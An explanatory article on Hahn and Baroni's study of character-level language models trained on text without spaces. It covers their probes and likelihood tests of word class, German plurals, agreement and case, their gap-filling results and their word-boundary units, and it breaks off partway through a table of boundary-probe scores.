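# Hahn and Baroni's "Tabula Nearly Rasa": what character-level language models learn from text without spaces

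## The question and the models

*Tabula Nearly Rasa* (2019) studies what a neural network can learn about a language without any information about where words begin and end. Michael Hahn and Marco Baroni removed all the spaces from English, German and Italian text, trained networks to predict the next character, and then tested what the networks had learned about word classes, plurals, agreement, case and meaning. The better of their two types of network passed most of the tests and usually came fairly close to a comparison model that had a list of words from the start.

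Hahn was at Stanford University and did part of the work as an intern at Facebook AI Research, where Baroni worked. Baroni also held posts in Barcelona, at Universitat Pompeu Fabra and the Catalan Institution for Research and Advanced Studies. The paper appeared in September 2019 in volume 7 of *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. The paper's title plays on *tabula rasa*, Latin for "blank slate".

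### Why remove the spaces?

Before training most language models of the 2010s, engineers split the text into words and gave the network a fixed list of them, so the network did not have to learn that "the" and "cat" are separate items. Hahn and Baroni accept this as engineering but think it makes the networks less interesting as models of language learning, because finding the words is one of the main difficulties a learner faces. Even linguists who believe that much of grammar is inborn do not think babies are born knowing the words of their language.

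Children hear continuous speech, without gaps where written text has spaces. *Speech Segmentation and Cross-Situational Word Learning in Parallel* (2023) puts the share of words that learners hear in isolation at about 10%, and words like "the" practically never occur alone. In the slides for an October 2018 talk on the project, Baroni and Hahn gave the example of a child who hears "lookatbaby" and has to work out that it contains "look", "at" and "baby" rather than "lookat", "ba" and "by". *Use of Statistical and Acoustic Cues for Speech Segmentation* (2025) notes that one syllable predicts the next better within a word than across a word boundary. The sequence therefore contains at least some information about where words begin and end, and a network trained only to predict the sequence might plausibly find it.

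It is also unclear what counts as a word. Haspelmath (2011), in *The indeterminacy of word segmentation and the nature of morphology and syntax*, examined ten criteria that linguists use, such as whether a speaker can pause there or whether the item can stand alone as an utterance. He found that no criterion, and no combination of them, picks out the things that linguists write as words. For example, an old proposal defines a word as the smallest form that can stand alone. By that definition "firewater" is not a word, because "fire" and "water" can each stand alone, but "to Lagos" is, because "to" cannot. Spaces are not a reliable guide either. Western scribes adopted them only about a thousand years ago, and the conventions are inconsistent. Germans write *zu gehen* ("to go") with a space but *wegzugehen* ("to go away") without one. Haspelmath suspects that the idea of a universal "word"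 may come from our writing habits.

He has since produced his own definition. In the 2023 version, given in Grammaticon, an online glossary of grammatical terms, a word is a minimal form that can stand alone, or a clitic (a dependent little form like the English possessive *'s*), or a root or compound together with whatever affixes it needs. According to the entry, this fits how linguists use the term but hardly makes "word" a basic concept of grammar. Hahn and Baroni's motivation therefore still seems to hold. A definition made of several alternatives may be convenient for linguists, but it is hard to see why a learner would have to start from it. Speakers also seem to store units of several sizes. Hahn and Baroni mention prefixes like "pre-", fixed pairs like "hot dog", and a single word of Chukchi, a language of north-eastern Siberia, that means "I have a fierce headache".

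The title includes "nearly" because the networks do not start from nothing. Their input is already divided into letters. Hahn and Baroni assume that letters correspond reasonably well to speech sounds, and hence that the learner has already turned a continuous signal into a string of separate units, which by their account children can do a few months after birth. They also kept the punctuation, arguing that it does a similar job to intonation and pauses in speech. This gives the networks real help, since every comma and full stop also marks the end of a word. But they put everything in lower case, which removes a cue that readers of German have, the capital letter on every noun. A network's design also gives it a kind of head start, as Baroni later argued.

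### Predicting the next character

A language model assigns probabilities to whatever might come next in a text. A character model does this one character at a time. After "thecatsatonthem" it might give "a" a probability of 0.5 (the word could be "mat"), give "o" 0.1, and spread the rest over the other symbols. Then it receives the actual next character and makes a new prediction. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole string:

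P(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". If a model gives "c" a probability of 0.04, "a" a probability of 0.2 after "c", and "t" a probability of 0.1 after "ca", then the probability of "cat" is 0.04 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0008.

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the character that actually came next gets a higher probability. The training text has no labels for nouns or plurals. If a network learns to treat nouns differently from verbs, it is because the distinction helps it predict characters. For instance, a noun is much more likely than a verb after "onthe".

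Hahn and Baroni used two kinds of recurrent network, which is a network that works through a sequence step by step and carries a memory along. In the simple RNN the memory is one list of numbers, the hidden state h. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, write it like this:

hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ)

yₜ = softmax(V hₜ)

xₜ is the current character in numerical form, and hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from one step earlier. U, W and V are tables of weights that are the same at every step, and g is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each number in h is the activation of one unit.

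In principle hₜ can hold information from the very beginning of the text, but in practice it mostly reflects the last few steps. Jurafsky and Martin give two reasons. First, the same numbers have to serve the current prediction and store what later predictions will need. Second, during training the error signal is multiplied at each step as it travels back, so it often shrinks to almost nothing before it reaches the relevant step. In their example, "The flights the airline was canceling were full", "were" depends on "flights". A word model has to carry that information across four words, and a character model without spaces has to carry it across 22 letters, so this weakness of the simple RNN ought to hurt more here than in word-based models.

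The LSTM (long short-term memory network), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, has a second list of numbers, c, for storage:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists item by item, and gₜ is the new information that could be stored, which the network computes from the current character and the previous hidden state. The gates fₜ, iₜ and oₜ are lists of values between 0 and 1, which the network computes at each step from the same two inputs. The forget gate f sets how much of the old storage is kept, the add gate i sets how much new information is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the storage goes into the hidden state. If f stays near 1 and i near 0 for some stored number, that number can pass through 22 letters almost unchanged. Hahn and Baroni included the simple RNN as a baseline, to see which tasks need this longer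 memory.

The transformer, a different architecture, has largely replaced both designs and is used in most of today's large language models. These models read words or pieces of words, which Jurafsky and Martin call tokens.

### The word model and the words it lacks

For comparison, Hahn and Baroni trained a word model in each language. It is also an LSTM, but it reads text already split into words, and its vocabulary contains only the 50,000 most frequent ones. Word models of this period typically replaced all out-of-vocabulary words with a single "unknown" symbol, as Cotterell and colleagues (2018) describe in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, so the network received the same input for any two of them. A larger vocabulary would help only up to a point, because the number of distinct words keeps growing as the text gets longer. Jurafsky and Martin put the growth at slightly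 more than the square root of the text's length.

A character model has no such gap because it can read any string of letters. If a rare noun has a familiar ending or appears among familiar words, the model may be able to make a decent guess. This difference complicates the comparison between the two models. Depending on the test, Hahn and Baroni either leave out the items that the word model lacks, which makes the test easier for it, or let it guess at random on them, which can lower its score a lot.

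### Two ways of testing

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the hidden state. The character model reads a word letter by letter, and the experimenter records the hidden state after the last letter and trains the probe on a few labelled examples. Suppose the hidden state had only two units, and the first was near 0.2 after singular nouns and near 0.8 after plural nouns. The probe would learn to classify a noun as plural whenever the first unit is above 0.5. If this also worked for nouns outside its training examples, one would conclude that the hidden state encodes number. The real probes use logistic regression, which does the same with a weighted sum over many units. Hahn and Baroni kept the probes simple and their training sets small, and froze the character model's weights, so that the probe could not learn much on its own. A probe may still succeed because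 plurals happen to be spelled alike, so the controls are very important. A successful probe also does not prove that the network uses the information when it predicts.

The likelihood comparison needs no extra classifier. The experimenter gives the model a correct phrase and one or more incorrect versions, and the model passes if it gives the correct one the highest probability. For example, a model would pass if it gave "sheishere." a probability of three in a billion and "sheamhere." a probability of one in a billion. Linzen and colleagues had introduced this kind of test for word-based networks in 2016. For character models, the versions should have the same length, because each further character multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so longer strings tend to be less probable whether or not they are grammatical. Hahn and Baroni therefore could not use the existing test sets and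 built their own.

Without spaces, the input to a character model also doesn't mark where a word ends. *Baum* ("tree", masculine), for example, may be the start of *Baumwolle* ("cotton", feminine), which takes a different article. Where this could affect the results, Hahn and Baroni put full stops around the phrase.

### Training and scores

The training text came from the full Wikipedia in each language: 2,333 million words of English, 819 million of German and 463 million of Italian. English had about five times as much text as Italian, which could affect comparisons between languages. Hahn and Baroni set aside 50,000 paragraphs per language for tuning and another 50,000 for testing. The models' character sets had 60 symbols for English, 73 for German and 59 for Italian. The LSTMs had two or three layers of 1,024 units, and the simple RNNs had two layers of 2,048.

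Hahn and Baroni stopped training every model after 72 hours because their computing resources were limited. None of the models had begun to overfit, that is, to fit their training text at the expense of new text. But a footnote cautions that the simple RNNs may have been further than the LSTMs from the point where more training stops helping. So when a simple RNN does badly on a test, its short memory is the likely cause, but too little training could also be a cause.

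The usual score for a character model is bits per character, which *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity* (2024) defines as the average cross-entropy per character. To compute it, one takes −log₂ of the probability the model gave to each actual character and averages the results over the test text. Lower scores are better. A model that gave equal probability to each of 60 symbols would score 5.9 bits. The score for word models is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing among.

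| | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no spaces (bits per character) | 1.62 | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| LSTM, spaces kept (bits per character) | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| Simple RNN, no spaces (bits per character) | 2.08 | 1.83 | 1.97 |
| Word model (perplexity) | 48.99 | 37.96 | 42.02 |

With 1.62 bits per character, the English LSTM is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among three equally likely characters. This figure is 23% higher than for the version with spaces, mostly because spaces are easy to predict and pull that version's average down. Counting bits per word removes this effect. The following arithmetic is not Hahn and Baroni's, and it ignores punctuation. If an English word has 4.7 letters on average, it takes 4.7 × 1.62 ≈ 7.6 bits without spaces. With spaces, there is one more character per word, and the total is 5.7 × 1.32 ≈ 7.5 bits, so the gap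 is about 1%. With an average of 5.5 letters, which may be more accurate for an encyclopedia, the gap would be about 4%. Some gap is expected, since a space also helps predict the letters around it, and it might be a little larger if Hahn and Baroni had tuned the models with spaces separately.

The models also perform reasonably well compared with others of their time. The best model of Merity and colleagues (2018) reached 1.23 bits per character on English Wikipedia text with spaces, and the fairer figure to compare from Hahn and Baroni is 1.32. Gulordava and colleagues (2018) reported perplexities of 51.9 for English and 44.9 for Italian from word-based LSTMs with vocabularies of the same size. These are slightly worse than the results of Hahn and Baroni's word models, which are therefore a fair baseline for the character models.

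The scores don't establish whether the word model or the character model is better. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* warns against comparing such figures across different sets of symbols. The word model's perplexity of 48.99 amounts to 5.6 bits per word, apparently far better than the character model's 7.6, but the word model never has to spell a rare word. It only has to predict that some unknown word comes next. Cotterell and colleagues point out that replacing more words with an unknown-word symbol artificially improves perplexity while making the model less useful. A proper comparison needs tasks that both models can attempt, such as choosing the right article for a noun.

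## Tests of word class, number, agreement and meaning

### Nouns and verbs

The first experiment tests whether a probe can separate nouns from verbs using only the character model's hidden state. Hahn and Baroni took 500 nouns and 500 verbs from the German Wikipedia text and the same number from the Italian. Because a word's ending often reveals its class, they chose only German words ending in *-en*, like *Westen* ("west") and *stehen* ("to stand"), and Italian words ending in *-re*, like *autore* ("author") and *dire* ("to say"). The model read each word without a surrounding sentence. In each language, they trained the probe on ten nouns and ten verbs and tested it on the other 980 words. They repeated this with 100 random choices of training words and averaged the scores.

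Other letters in a word may still give hints. To measure how much spelling alone reveals, Hahn and Baroni trained an LSTM as an autoencoder, a network that reads a word and then has to reproduce it. It received only single words, so it could learn about their spelling but not about the contexts in which they occur.

| Accuracy (%) | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Autoencoder | 65.1 | 82.8 |
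| Simple RNN | 82.0 | 91.9 |
| LSTM | 89.0 | 95.0 |
| Word model, known words only | 97.4 | 96.0 |
| Word model, all words | 53.5 | 62.5 |

The LSTM makes about 70% fewer errors than the autoencoder in both languages, so its hidden state seems to contain information about word class that the model learned from running text. The gap might overstate this slightly, because the autoencoder's hidden state may contain useful hints in a form that a simple probe cannot find with 20 examples. All the words came from the training text, so the experiment does not show how well the model would do with nouns it had not seen.

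The word model's score depends heavily on how out-of-vocabulary words are treated, as its two rows show. These words made up 92.3% of the German words and 69.4% of the Italian ones, and Hahn and Baroni let the word model guess on them. If it gets 97.4% of the known German words right and half of the others, its total should be 0.077 × 97.4 + 0.923 × 50 ≈ 53.7, close to the reported 53.5. So the low score mostly reflects the size of the model's vocabulary.

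The 97.4, by contrast, may be too high. It rests on only about 77 German words, and these are the more frequent ones, which are probably easier for any model. Hahn and Baroni do not report how the LSTM did on the same words, and they warn against comparing this row with the others. In Italian, however, the LSTM's score on all words is only one point below the word model's score on the words it knows, so being tested only on known words can't give the word model much of an advantage there.

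### German plurals

German forms plurals in several ways. Dankers, Langedijk and colleagues counted the endings in a large collection of nouns from the online dictionary Wiktionary for *Generalising to German Plural Noun Classes* (2021). About 45% take *-n* or *-en*, 26% take *-e*, 17% take no ending, 5% take *-s* and 3.5% take *-er*. Some nouns also change their vowel, as in *Wald*, *Wälder* ("forest"), and a few change only the vowel, as in *Apfel*, *Äpfel* ("apple").

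German forms plurals in several ways, so a probe can test whether a network represents plurals in general or only recognises certain endings. Hahn and Baroni trained the probe on nouns with plurals in *-n*, *-s* and *-e*, such as *Geschichten* ("stories"), *Radios* and *Pferde* ("horses"), with 15 singulars and plurals from each class. They then tested it on 127 plurals in *-r*, such as *Lieder* ("songs"), and on 38 plurals that differ from the singular only in the vowel, together with their singulars. They repeated the experiment 200 times with different training words.

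To control for length, Hahn and Baroni chose singulars and plurals of about the same length, because plurals tend to be longer and recurrent networks do exploit this kind of cue. Dankers and colleagues found that LSTMs trained to produce German plurals used the rare ending *-s* mainly for short words. The networks chose *-s* less often when the researchers put another noun in front to make a compound, although the last part of a German compound normally determines its plural. Hahn and Baroni also made *e* as the final vowel equally common in singulars and plurals, because it is a strong sign of a plural in the training classes.

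The table also includes the results from the draft that Hahn and Baroni showed in their October 2018 talk. In that draft, they controlled for length but not for *e*.

| Accuracy (%) | *-n*, *-s*, *-e* (training classes) | *-r* | Vowel change | *-r*, 2018 draft | Vowel change, 2018 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 61.4 | 50.7 | 51.9 | 73.8 | 59.2 |
| Simple RNN | 65.4 | 59.8 | 56.7 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
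| LSTM | 71.5 | 78.8 | 60.8 | 88.2 | 52.8 |
| Word model, known words only | 97.1 | 90.7 | 97.5 | 86.6 | 96.7 |
| Word model, all words | 77.3 | 77.1 | 74.2 | 73.1 | 77.6 |

In the published version, the LSTM reaches 78.8% on plurals in *-r*, such as *Lieder*, although the probe had not seen that ending in training. The autoencoder is at chance. The LSTM's hidden state must therefore contain some information about plurality that does not depend on one particular ending. But on plurals marked only by a vowel change, such as *Äpfel*, its accuracy drops to 60.8%. If the network represented number as a fully abstract property, the two types should be about equally easy. Hahn and Baroni conclude that its representation of number is only somewhat abstract and works better for a new ending than for a change inside the word. The word model has no such difficulty with words in its vocabulary. It has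 no access to letters, so it treats *Apfel* and *Äpfel* as two different items and can learn their number only from context.

The 60.8% comes from only 38 nouns, or 76 test items, so by a rough calculation its standard error is up to 5.6 points. Hahn and Baroni report an error of 0.6 points, but this covers only the random choice of training words. Memory may also affect the score, because the changed vowel in *Äpfel* comes four letters before the end, whereas an ending is the last thing the network reads. Oddly, the LSTM does better on *-r* than on further nouns from the training classes, perhaps because many *-r* plurals also change their vowel. Hahn and Baroni do not discuss this.

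In the draft, the LSTM scored 88.2% on *-r* but only 52.8% on vowel change, which was worse than the autoencoder, and Hahn and Baroni drew the more negative conclusion that the character models did not generalise to these plurals. But the autoencoder, which captures only spelling, scored 73.8% on *-r* in the same test, so spelling alone must have revealed part of the answer.

The probe probably relied on whether the last vowel was an *e*. *Hunde* ("dogs") and *Wälder* both have an *e* there, while *Hund* and *Wald* do not, so a probe that learned this cue from the *-e* plurals would also do well on *-r*. The cue doesn't help with *Apfel* and *Äpfel*, which both have the *e*. When Hahn and Baroni balanced this cue, the autoencoder fell by 23 points on *-r*, while the LSTM fell by only 9 and gained 8 on vowel change, presumably because the probe now had to rely on other information in the hidden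 state. The control may not account for all of the change, because the word model, which has no access to the *e*, also shifted by three to five points when tested on all words.

### Agreement and case in German

The next experiments are likelihood comparisons, so they test what the model predicts and not just what a probe can find in its hidden state. Most of them involve the German word for "the", which depends on the gender of the noun and on its case, that is, its role in the sentence. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, give the singular forms:

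| | Nominative (subject) | Accusative (direct object) | Dative (indirect object) | Genitive (possessor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

To test grammatical gender, Hahn and Baroni took 4,581 nouns from a collection of grammatically annotated German sentences. They gave the model phrases such as *der sehr rote Baum* ("the very red tree") with each of the articles *der*, *die* and *das*, and counted a success if the phrase with the correct article was the most probable. All three articles have three letters, so differences in length could not affect the result. Each phrase had four versions, with either nothing, an adjective, *sehr* and an adjective, or *sehr extrem* and an adjective between the article and the noun. None of these added words reveals the noun's gender. Hahn and Baroni averaged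 the accuracy over the three genders, so a model that always chose the most common article would score 33%, the same as chance.

In *der sehr rote Baum*, a word model has to retain the article across two words, while a character model has to retain it across eight letters before the noun begins, and across 14 in the longest version. The character model also can't determine the noun's gender until the full stop after it, because *Baum* could be the start of the feminine *Baumwolle*.

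A model might pass just because *der Baum* is common in its training text. To check this, Hahn and Baroni used an n-gram baseline, which chooses the article that most often preceded the exact same words in the training text and guesses if there is a tie. When the article and noun were adjacent, the baseline did about as well as the LSTM. When an adjective came between them, the baseline fell to chance while the LSTM still did clearly better, so the LSTM cannot be relying only on memorized word sequences. The word model did best. The simple RNN did worse than the baseline when the article and noun were adjacent, and it fell to chance as more words came between them.

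The second test, on case, had the model choose between *dem* and *des* before *sehr roten Baum* (dative) and before *sehr roten Baums* (genitive). Hahn and Baroni kept the noun fixed and varied the article because *Baums* is one letter longer than *Baum*. They tested 4,509 nouns at each distance between article and noun, and chance was 50%. The LSTM stayed well above 80% even with three words in between. The word model again did best, and the n-gram baseline was at chance as soon as any word intervened. The simple RNN was above chance with one or two intervening words but got considerably worse with distance. This task may be easier than gender for a character model because the genitive *-s* is visible in the spelling, while the spelling of *Baum* doesn't show that it is masculine.

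The third test used the preposition *mit* ("with"), which requires the dative. In *mit der sehr roten* ("with the very red one"), the adjective must end in *-en*, so *rote* is wrong. Hahn and Baroni put such phrases into 1,629 real sentences, because *mit* can also be an adverb, in which case *rote* might be correct. The correct form is one letter longer, so any effect of length works against the character models.

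The models might also choose *roten* just because it is the more common form. Hahn and Baroni therefore repeated the test after removing everything up to and including *mit*. All the neural models did better with *mit* than without it, so they must have used the preposition. The LSTM did slightly better than the word model, and neither got worse as the number of adverbs rose from one to three. The simple RNN's accuracy started low and fell below chance, perhaps because of the extra letter.

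These results could mean that the LSTM has learned rules for gender and case, or that it has memorised many separate associations between articles and contexts. Drechsel and colleagues studied this question in six newer models, all transformers. They calculated how a model's weights would have to change for it to predict, say, *die* rather than *der* before nominative nouns, and then applied the change. In a model that worked strictly by rules, this should not affect other combinations of gender and case. It often did, and they conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. This shows that even near-perfect agreement is compatible with memorisation, though it does not prove that Hahn and Baroni's LSTMs also rely on it.

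### Agreement in Italian

Many Italian nouns have a masculine form in *-o* and a feminine form in *-a*. Hahn and Baroni compared phrases such as *il congeniale candidato* ("the congenial candidate", masculine) and *la congeniale candidata* (feminine) with versions that have the wrong article. The adjective ends in *-e* for both genders, so it does not indicate the noun's gender. They chose nouns whose two forms were about equally frequent or both common, and excluded every adjective-noun pair that occurred in the training text, so an n-gram baseline performs at chance. This gave 15,005 pairs of phrases.

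In two further tests, an adverb separates the article from an adjective. One tests gender, as in *il meno alieno* and *la meno aliena* ("the less alien one"), and the other tests number, as in *la meno aliena* and *le meno aliene*. The number test uses only feminine forms because their singular and plural have the same length.

| Accuracy (%, chance 50) | LSTM | Simple RNN | Word model |
|---|---|---|---|
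| Article and noun, gender | 93.1 | 79.2 | 97.4 |
| Article and adjective, gender | 99.5 | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| Article and adjective, number | 99.0 | 84.5 | 100.0 |

The first row is the most informative. The other two tests contain only 88 and 99 pairs, and they use three very common adverbs, along with adjectives that occur at least 1,000 or 500 times in the training text. Hahn and Baroni suggest this may be why the gender test was so easy. The visible endings also help, since a model could do well by learning that *-o* tends to follow *il* and *-a* tends to follow *la*.

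The last two Italian tests contained only words in the word model's vocabulary. In the other agreement tests the word model had an advantage, because Hahn and Baroni left out phrases containing words outside its vocabulary. In the German case test, 81.3% of the nouns had at least one form missing from that vocabulary. But the character models scored only slightly higher on the reduced sets than on the full ones, so the selection of phrases does not explain the word model's lead. The cause is still unclear. As Goriely, Diehl Martinez and colleagues point out in *From Babble to Words* (2024), the two kinds of model differ both in whether they read characters or words and in whether their text has spaces, and Hahn and Baroni did not test these differences separately.

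A more serious limit, which Hahn and Baroni acknowledge, is that none of the tests has a distracting noun between the words that agree. In the English phrase "the girl you met yesterday through her friends thinks", for example, the verb has to agree with "girl" and not with the nearer "friends". Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, gave word-based LSTMs and Italian speakers sentences of this kind, and both made more errors as the number of distracting words rose. Errors increased faster in grammatical but meaningless sentences, where the sense of the words could not help. Across the whole Italian test, the LSTMs were still close to the human average, scoring 92.1% against 94.5% on normal sentences and 85.5% against 88.4% on meaningless ones.

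In Hahn and Baroni's test phrases, the only article before the noun is the one that belongs to it. A German phrase like *das der Frau gehörende Haus* ("the house belonging to the woman") would be harder, because *der Frau* comes between *das* and its noun, *Haus*. The tests therefore show that the LSTM can retain an article over a distance, but not that it can identify which of two articles belongs to a noun.

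### Filling a gap in a sentence

The test of meaning is in English because a suitable set of questions already existed in that language. Zweig and Burges (2012), in *A Challenge Set for Advancing Language Modeling*, took 1,040 sentences from five Sherlock Holmes books and removed one fairly rare word from each. The task is to pick the original word from five options. In one sentence about what a woman might be to a man, the missing word is followed by "his friend, or his mistress", and the options are "client", "musings", "discomfiture", "choice" and "opportunity". "Client" fits best because "friend" and "mistress" also refer to people.

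For the wrong options, a simple language model proposed rare words that fit the two words before the gap, and a second step kept the 30 that best predicted the next word. Human judges then chose four that were grammatical but clearly worse than the original. The words next to the gap are therefore little help in finding the answer. Zweig and Burges's own n-gram models scored between 31% and 39%, while a person who answered 100 questions got 91% right.

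Hahn and Baroni inserted each option and chose the one that made the whole sentence most probable. Victorian detective stories are very different from Wikipedia, so they also trained new models on the 41 million words of mostly 19th-century novels that come with the test. They again removed the spaces for the character models.

| Accuracy (%, chance 20) | Trained on Wikipedia | Trained on novels |
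|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 34.1 | 59.0 |
| Simple RNN | 24.3 | 24.0 |
| Word model | 37.1 | 63.3 |

The novels contain less than 2% as much text as the English Wikipedia, yet the LSTM trained on them did far better than the one trained on Wikipedia. This suggests that much of the task depends on knowing which words often go together in this kind of prose. The LSTM trained on novels scored 59.0%, which also beat several earlier word-based models, including an LSTM that scored 56.0%.

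But the test doesn't require much understanding of a sentence as a whole. Zweig and Burges reached 49% by choosing the option most similar on average to the other words in the sentence, ignoring word order. Hahn and Baroni cite another method, based on how often words occur together, that reached 61.4%. They therefore describe the task as testing a "shallow form of word-level semantics", which seems right. The options also differ in length, which most of the agreement tests control for, though this is probably less of a problem because all five options are rare words.

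### Letter sequences and the simple RNN

The simple RNN learned almost nothing useful for the gap-filling test, although an earlier word-based simple RNN had scored 45.0%. Hahn and Baroni attribute the character-level model's failure to its short memory, and the decline with distance in the German tests fits this explanation.

In an experiment that appears in the 2018 draft but not in the published paper, Hahn and Baroni tested whether the models had learned which letters can follow each other. In Italian, for example, "br" is a possible sequence and "bt" is not, although "t" is more common than "r". For 11 such pairs in German and 11 in Italian, they removed all words containing either sequence from the training text, retrained the models, and compared the probabilities the models gave the two sequences. The LSTM gave the possible sequence a higher probability in all but two cases, so it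 had apparently learned something about classes of letters, such as vowels and consonants, from other sequences like "tr". The simple RNN gave the impossible sequence a higher probability every time, presumably because its second letter was more common.

The letters are adjacent, so the difficulty cannot have been remembering the first one. Hahn and Baroni found the result surprising and suggested that a network may need wider contexts to learn the classes. Insufficient training could also explain the result. The test may also be flawed. Removing words may not have removed every "bt", because in text without spaces the last letter of one word and the first letter of the next also form a pair.

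## How the networks track word boundaries

To choose the right article for *Baum*, a character model almost certainly has to treat the word's four letters as a unit in some way. The tests above are therefore indirect evidence that the networks have some information about words. Hahn and Baroni also tested directly whether the networks track where words end.

The idea goes back to Jeffrey Elman's *Finding structure in time* (1990), in which he trained a simple RNN to predict the next letter of text without spaces. As Goriely and Buttery (2025) recount in *BabyLM's First Words*, he noticed that the network's prediction error rose at the start of each new word. In "lookatbaby", for example, the final "y" is easy to predict from "lookatbab", but the next word could begin with almost any letter. A learner could therefore find many boundaries by noticing where its prediction error rises.

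Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, trained an LSTM with 256 units on English Wikipedia text that still had its spaces, and recorded which inputs activated each unit most. One unit's activation tended to peak at the last letter of a word. It also peaked after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly".

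Kementchedjhieva and Lopez had two reasons to doubt that the unit was simply predicting the next space. It did not peak at a closing bracket, which a space usually follows, and its activation hardly correlated (0.08) with the probability that the model gave to a space. This is fairly convincing, but a space had followed nearly every word in the training text, so the result doesn't show that a network would develop such a unit if it had to find the words by itself.

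The same problem affects some newer work. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes H-Net, a much larger model that learns where to cut text into chunks while learning to predict the text. H-Net cuts mainly at spaces and often still cuts between words when the spaces are removed, but it too was trained on text with spaces.

### The 2018 segmentation experiment

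In their 2018 draft, Hahn and Baroni applied Elman's idea to their own models. They trained a logistic classifier to decide whether a character is the first of a word, using three measures of the model's predictions. Surprisal is the negative log-probability of the character that actually came next. Entropy is the model's uncertainty before it received that character. Context PMI (pointwise mutual information) measures how much the preceding text helps to predict what follows:

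context PMI = log P(next 20 characters | preceding text) − log P(next 20 characters)

Surprisal and entropy should be high at the start of a word. Context PMI should be low there, because the first half of a word helps predict the second half much more than it helps predict the next word. For each character, the classifier received all three measures for that character, the three before it and the three after it (21 numbers), but not the letters themselves.

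The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed words that are correct) and recall (the share of actual words that the classifier found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Kawakami, Dyer and Blunsom (2018), in *Learning to Discover, Ground and Use Words with Segmental Neural Language Models*, give the example of dividing "do you see a boy" into "doyou see a boy". Three of the four proposed words are correct (75%), and they make up three of the five actual words (60%), so F1 is 66.7%. Scoring boundaries instead of words is more lenient. The same division has three of the four boundaries inside the sentence and no wrong ones, which gives an F1 of 85.7%.

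| F1 for words (%) | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 63 | 55 | 60 |
| Simple RNN | 61 | 51 | 60 |
| 8-gram model | 53 | 39 | 44 |

The 8-gram model predicts each character from the seven before it. The LSTM and the simple RNN both tracked word boundaries clearly better, so their predictions contain information about boundaries beyond the frequencies of short letter sequences. The RNN nearly matched the LSTM here, although it did much worse on most of the grammatical tests.

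Hahn and Baroni also retrained the LSTM on the Brent corpus of English speech to small children and compared it with a Bayesian model by Goldwater and colleagues (2009). The Bayesian model is designed for segmentation and has a built-in bias toward a fixed vocabulary in which a few words are very frequent. The LSTM's classifier scored 76.0 and the Bayesian model 72.3. This difference doesn't clearly show that the LSTM is better at segmentation, because its classifier had learned from examples with marked boundaries and the Bayesian model had not.

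To measure how well each method had recovered the vocabulary, Hahn and Baroni counted each distinct word only once. The LSTM's score fell to 49.2, and the Bayesian model's fell only to 61.9. Only 41% of the distinct words that the LSTM's classifier produced were correct, presumably because the classifier predicts each boundary separately and is not penalized for producing a string that occurs nowhere else.

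Many of the errors on English Wikipedia text were reasonable. Of the 30 sequences that the classifier most often failed to split, about half were grammatical words like "more than" and "such as", and others were phrases like "member of" or names like "New York". Of the 30 strings that it most often cut out of longer words, 17 were prefixes or suffixes like "re" and "ing". But eight were plain syllables like "la" and "ta", which it had no obvious linguistic reason to split off.

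Context PMI also reflects units larger than words. Hahn and Baroni ran a parser on German text and counted how many phrases begin or end between each pair of neighbouring characters. Average context PMI was lower where more phrases began or ended, so the model's predictions differ between a boundary separating two large phrases and one separating two words of the same phrase.

### The boundary units

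The published paper has a different experiment from an early version, partly thanks to a reviewer. In the early version, Hahn and Baroni looked for single units that track word boundaries, but accepted only those with a correlation of at least 0.70, a threshold they later called arbitrary. The reviewer encouraged them to look further, and they found that the best unit in the German LSTM had a correlation of 0.69.

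To find units that track word boundaries, Hahn and Baroni took 10,000 random positions from the training text, half of them at the last character of a word. They labeled these word-final positions 1 and the rest 0, and calculated how strongly each unit's activation correlated with the labels. Very few units in each network had a high correlation. The best units in the LSTMs reached 0.58 in English, 0.69 in German and 0.57 in Italian, and those in the simple RNNs reached 0.40, 0.46 and 0.46.

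Choosing the best of up to 4,096 units would produce some correlation by chance, but by a rough calculation only about 0.04 with this many positions, which is too little to explain the result. A more serious concern is that a unit could reach a fairly high correlation by responding to letters that often end words.

In the German word *Hauptaufgabe* ("main task"), the unit's activation peaks after each of the word's three parts, *haupt*, *auf* and *gabe*. The network reads from left to right, so at the "t" of *haupt* it cannot yet determine whether the word is complete. The unit also peaks after "but" in the English name "Buttrich". In Italian, it does not peak between the two words of *Sommo Pontefice* ("Supreme Pontiff", the Pope). They usually occur together, so the network can probably predict what comes after *Sommo* with little uncertainty.

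To measure how well the best unit tracks boundaries, Hahn and Baroni used a probe with a single threshold. If the unit's activation is above the threshold, the probe classifies the character as the end of a word. For comparison, they trained another probe on the full hidden state.

Hahn and Baroni tested both probes in two ways. In the easier test, the probes learned from 1,000 characters of ordinary text and classified a million more. In the harder test, half of the positions were word ends and half were not, and no test word appeared in the training examples. For positions inside a word, the same rule applied to the part of the word up to that point. A probe therefore could not succeed by recognising particular words.

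| | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary text (F1, %)** | | | |
| LSTM, best unit | 87.7 | 86.6 | 85.6 |
| LSTM, full hidden state | 93.0 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
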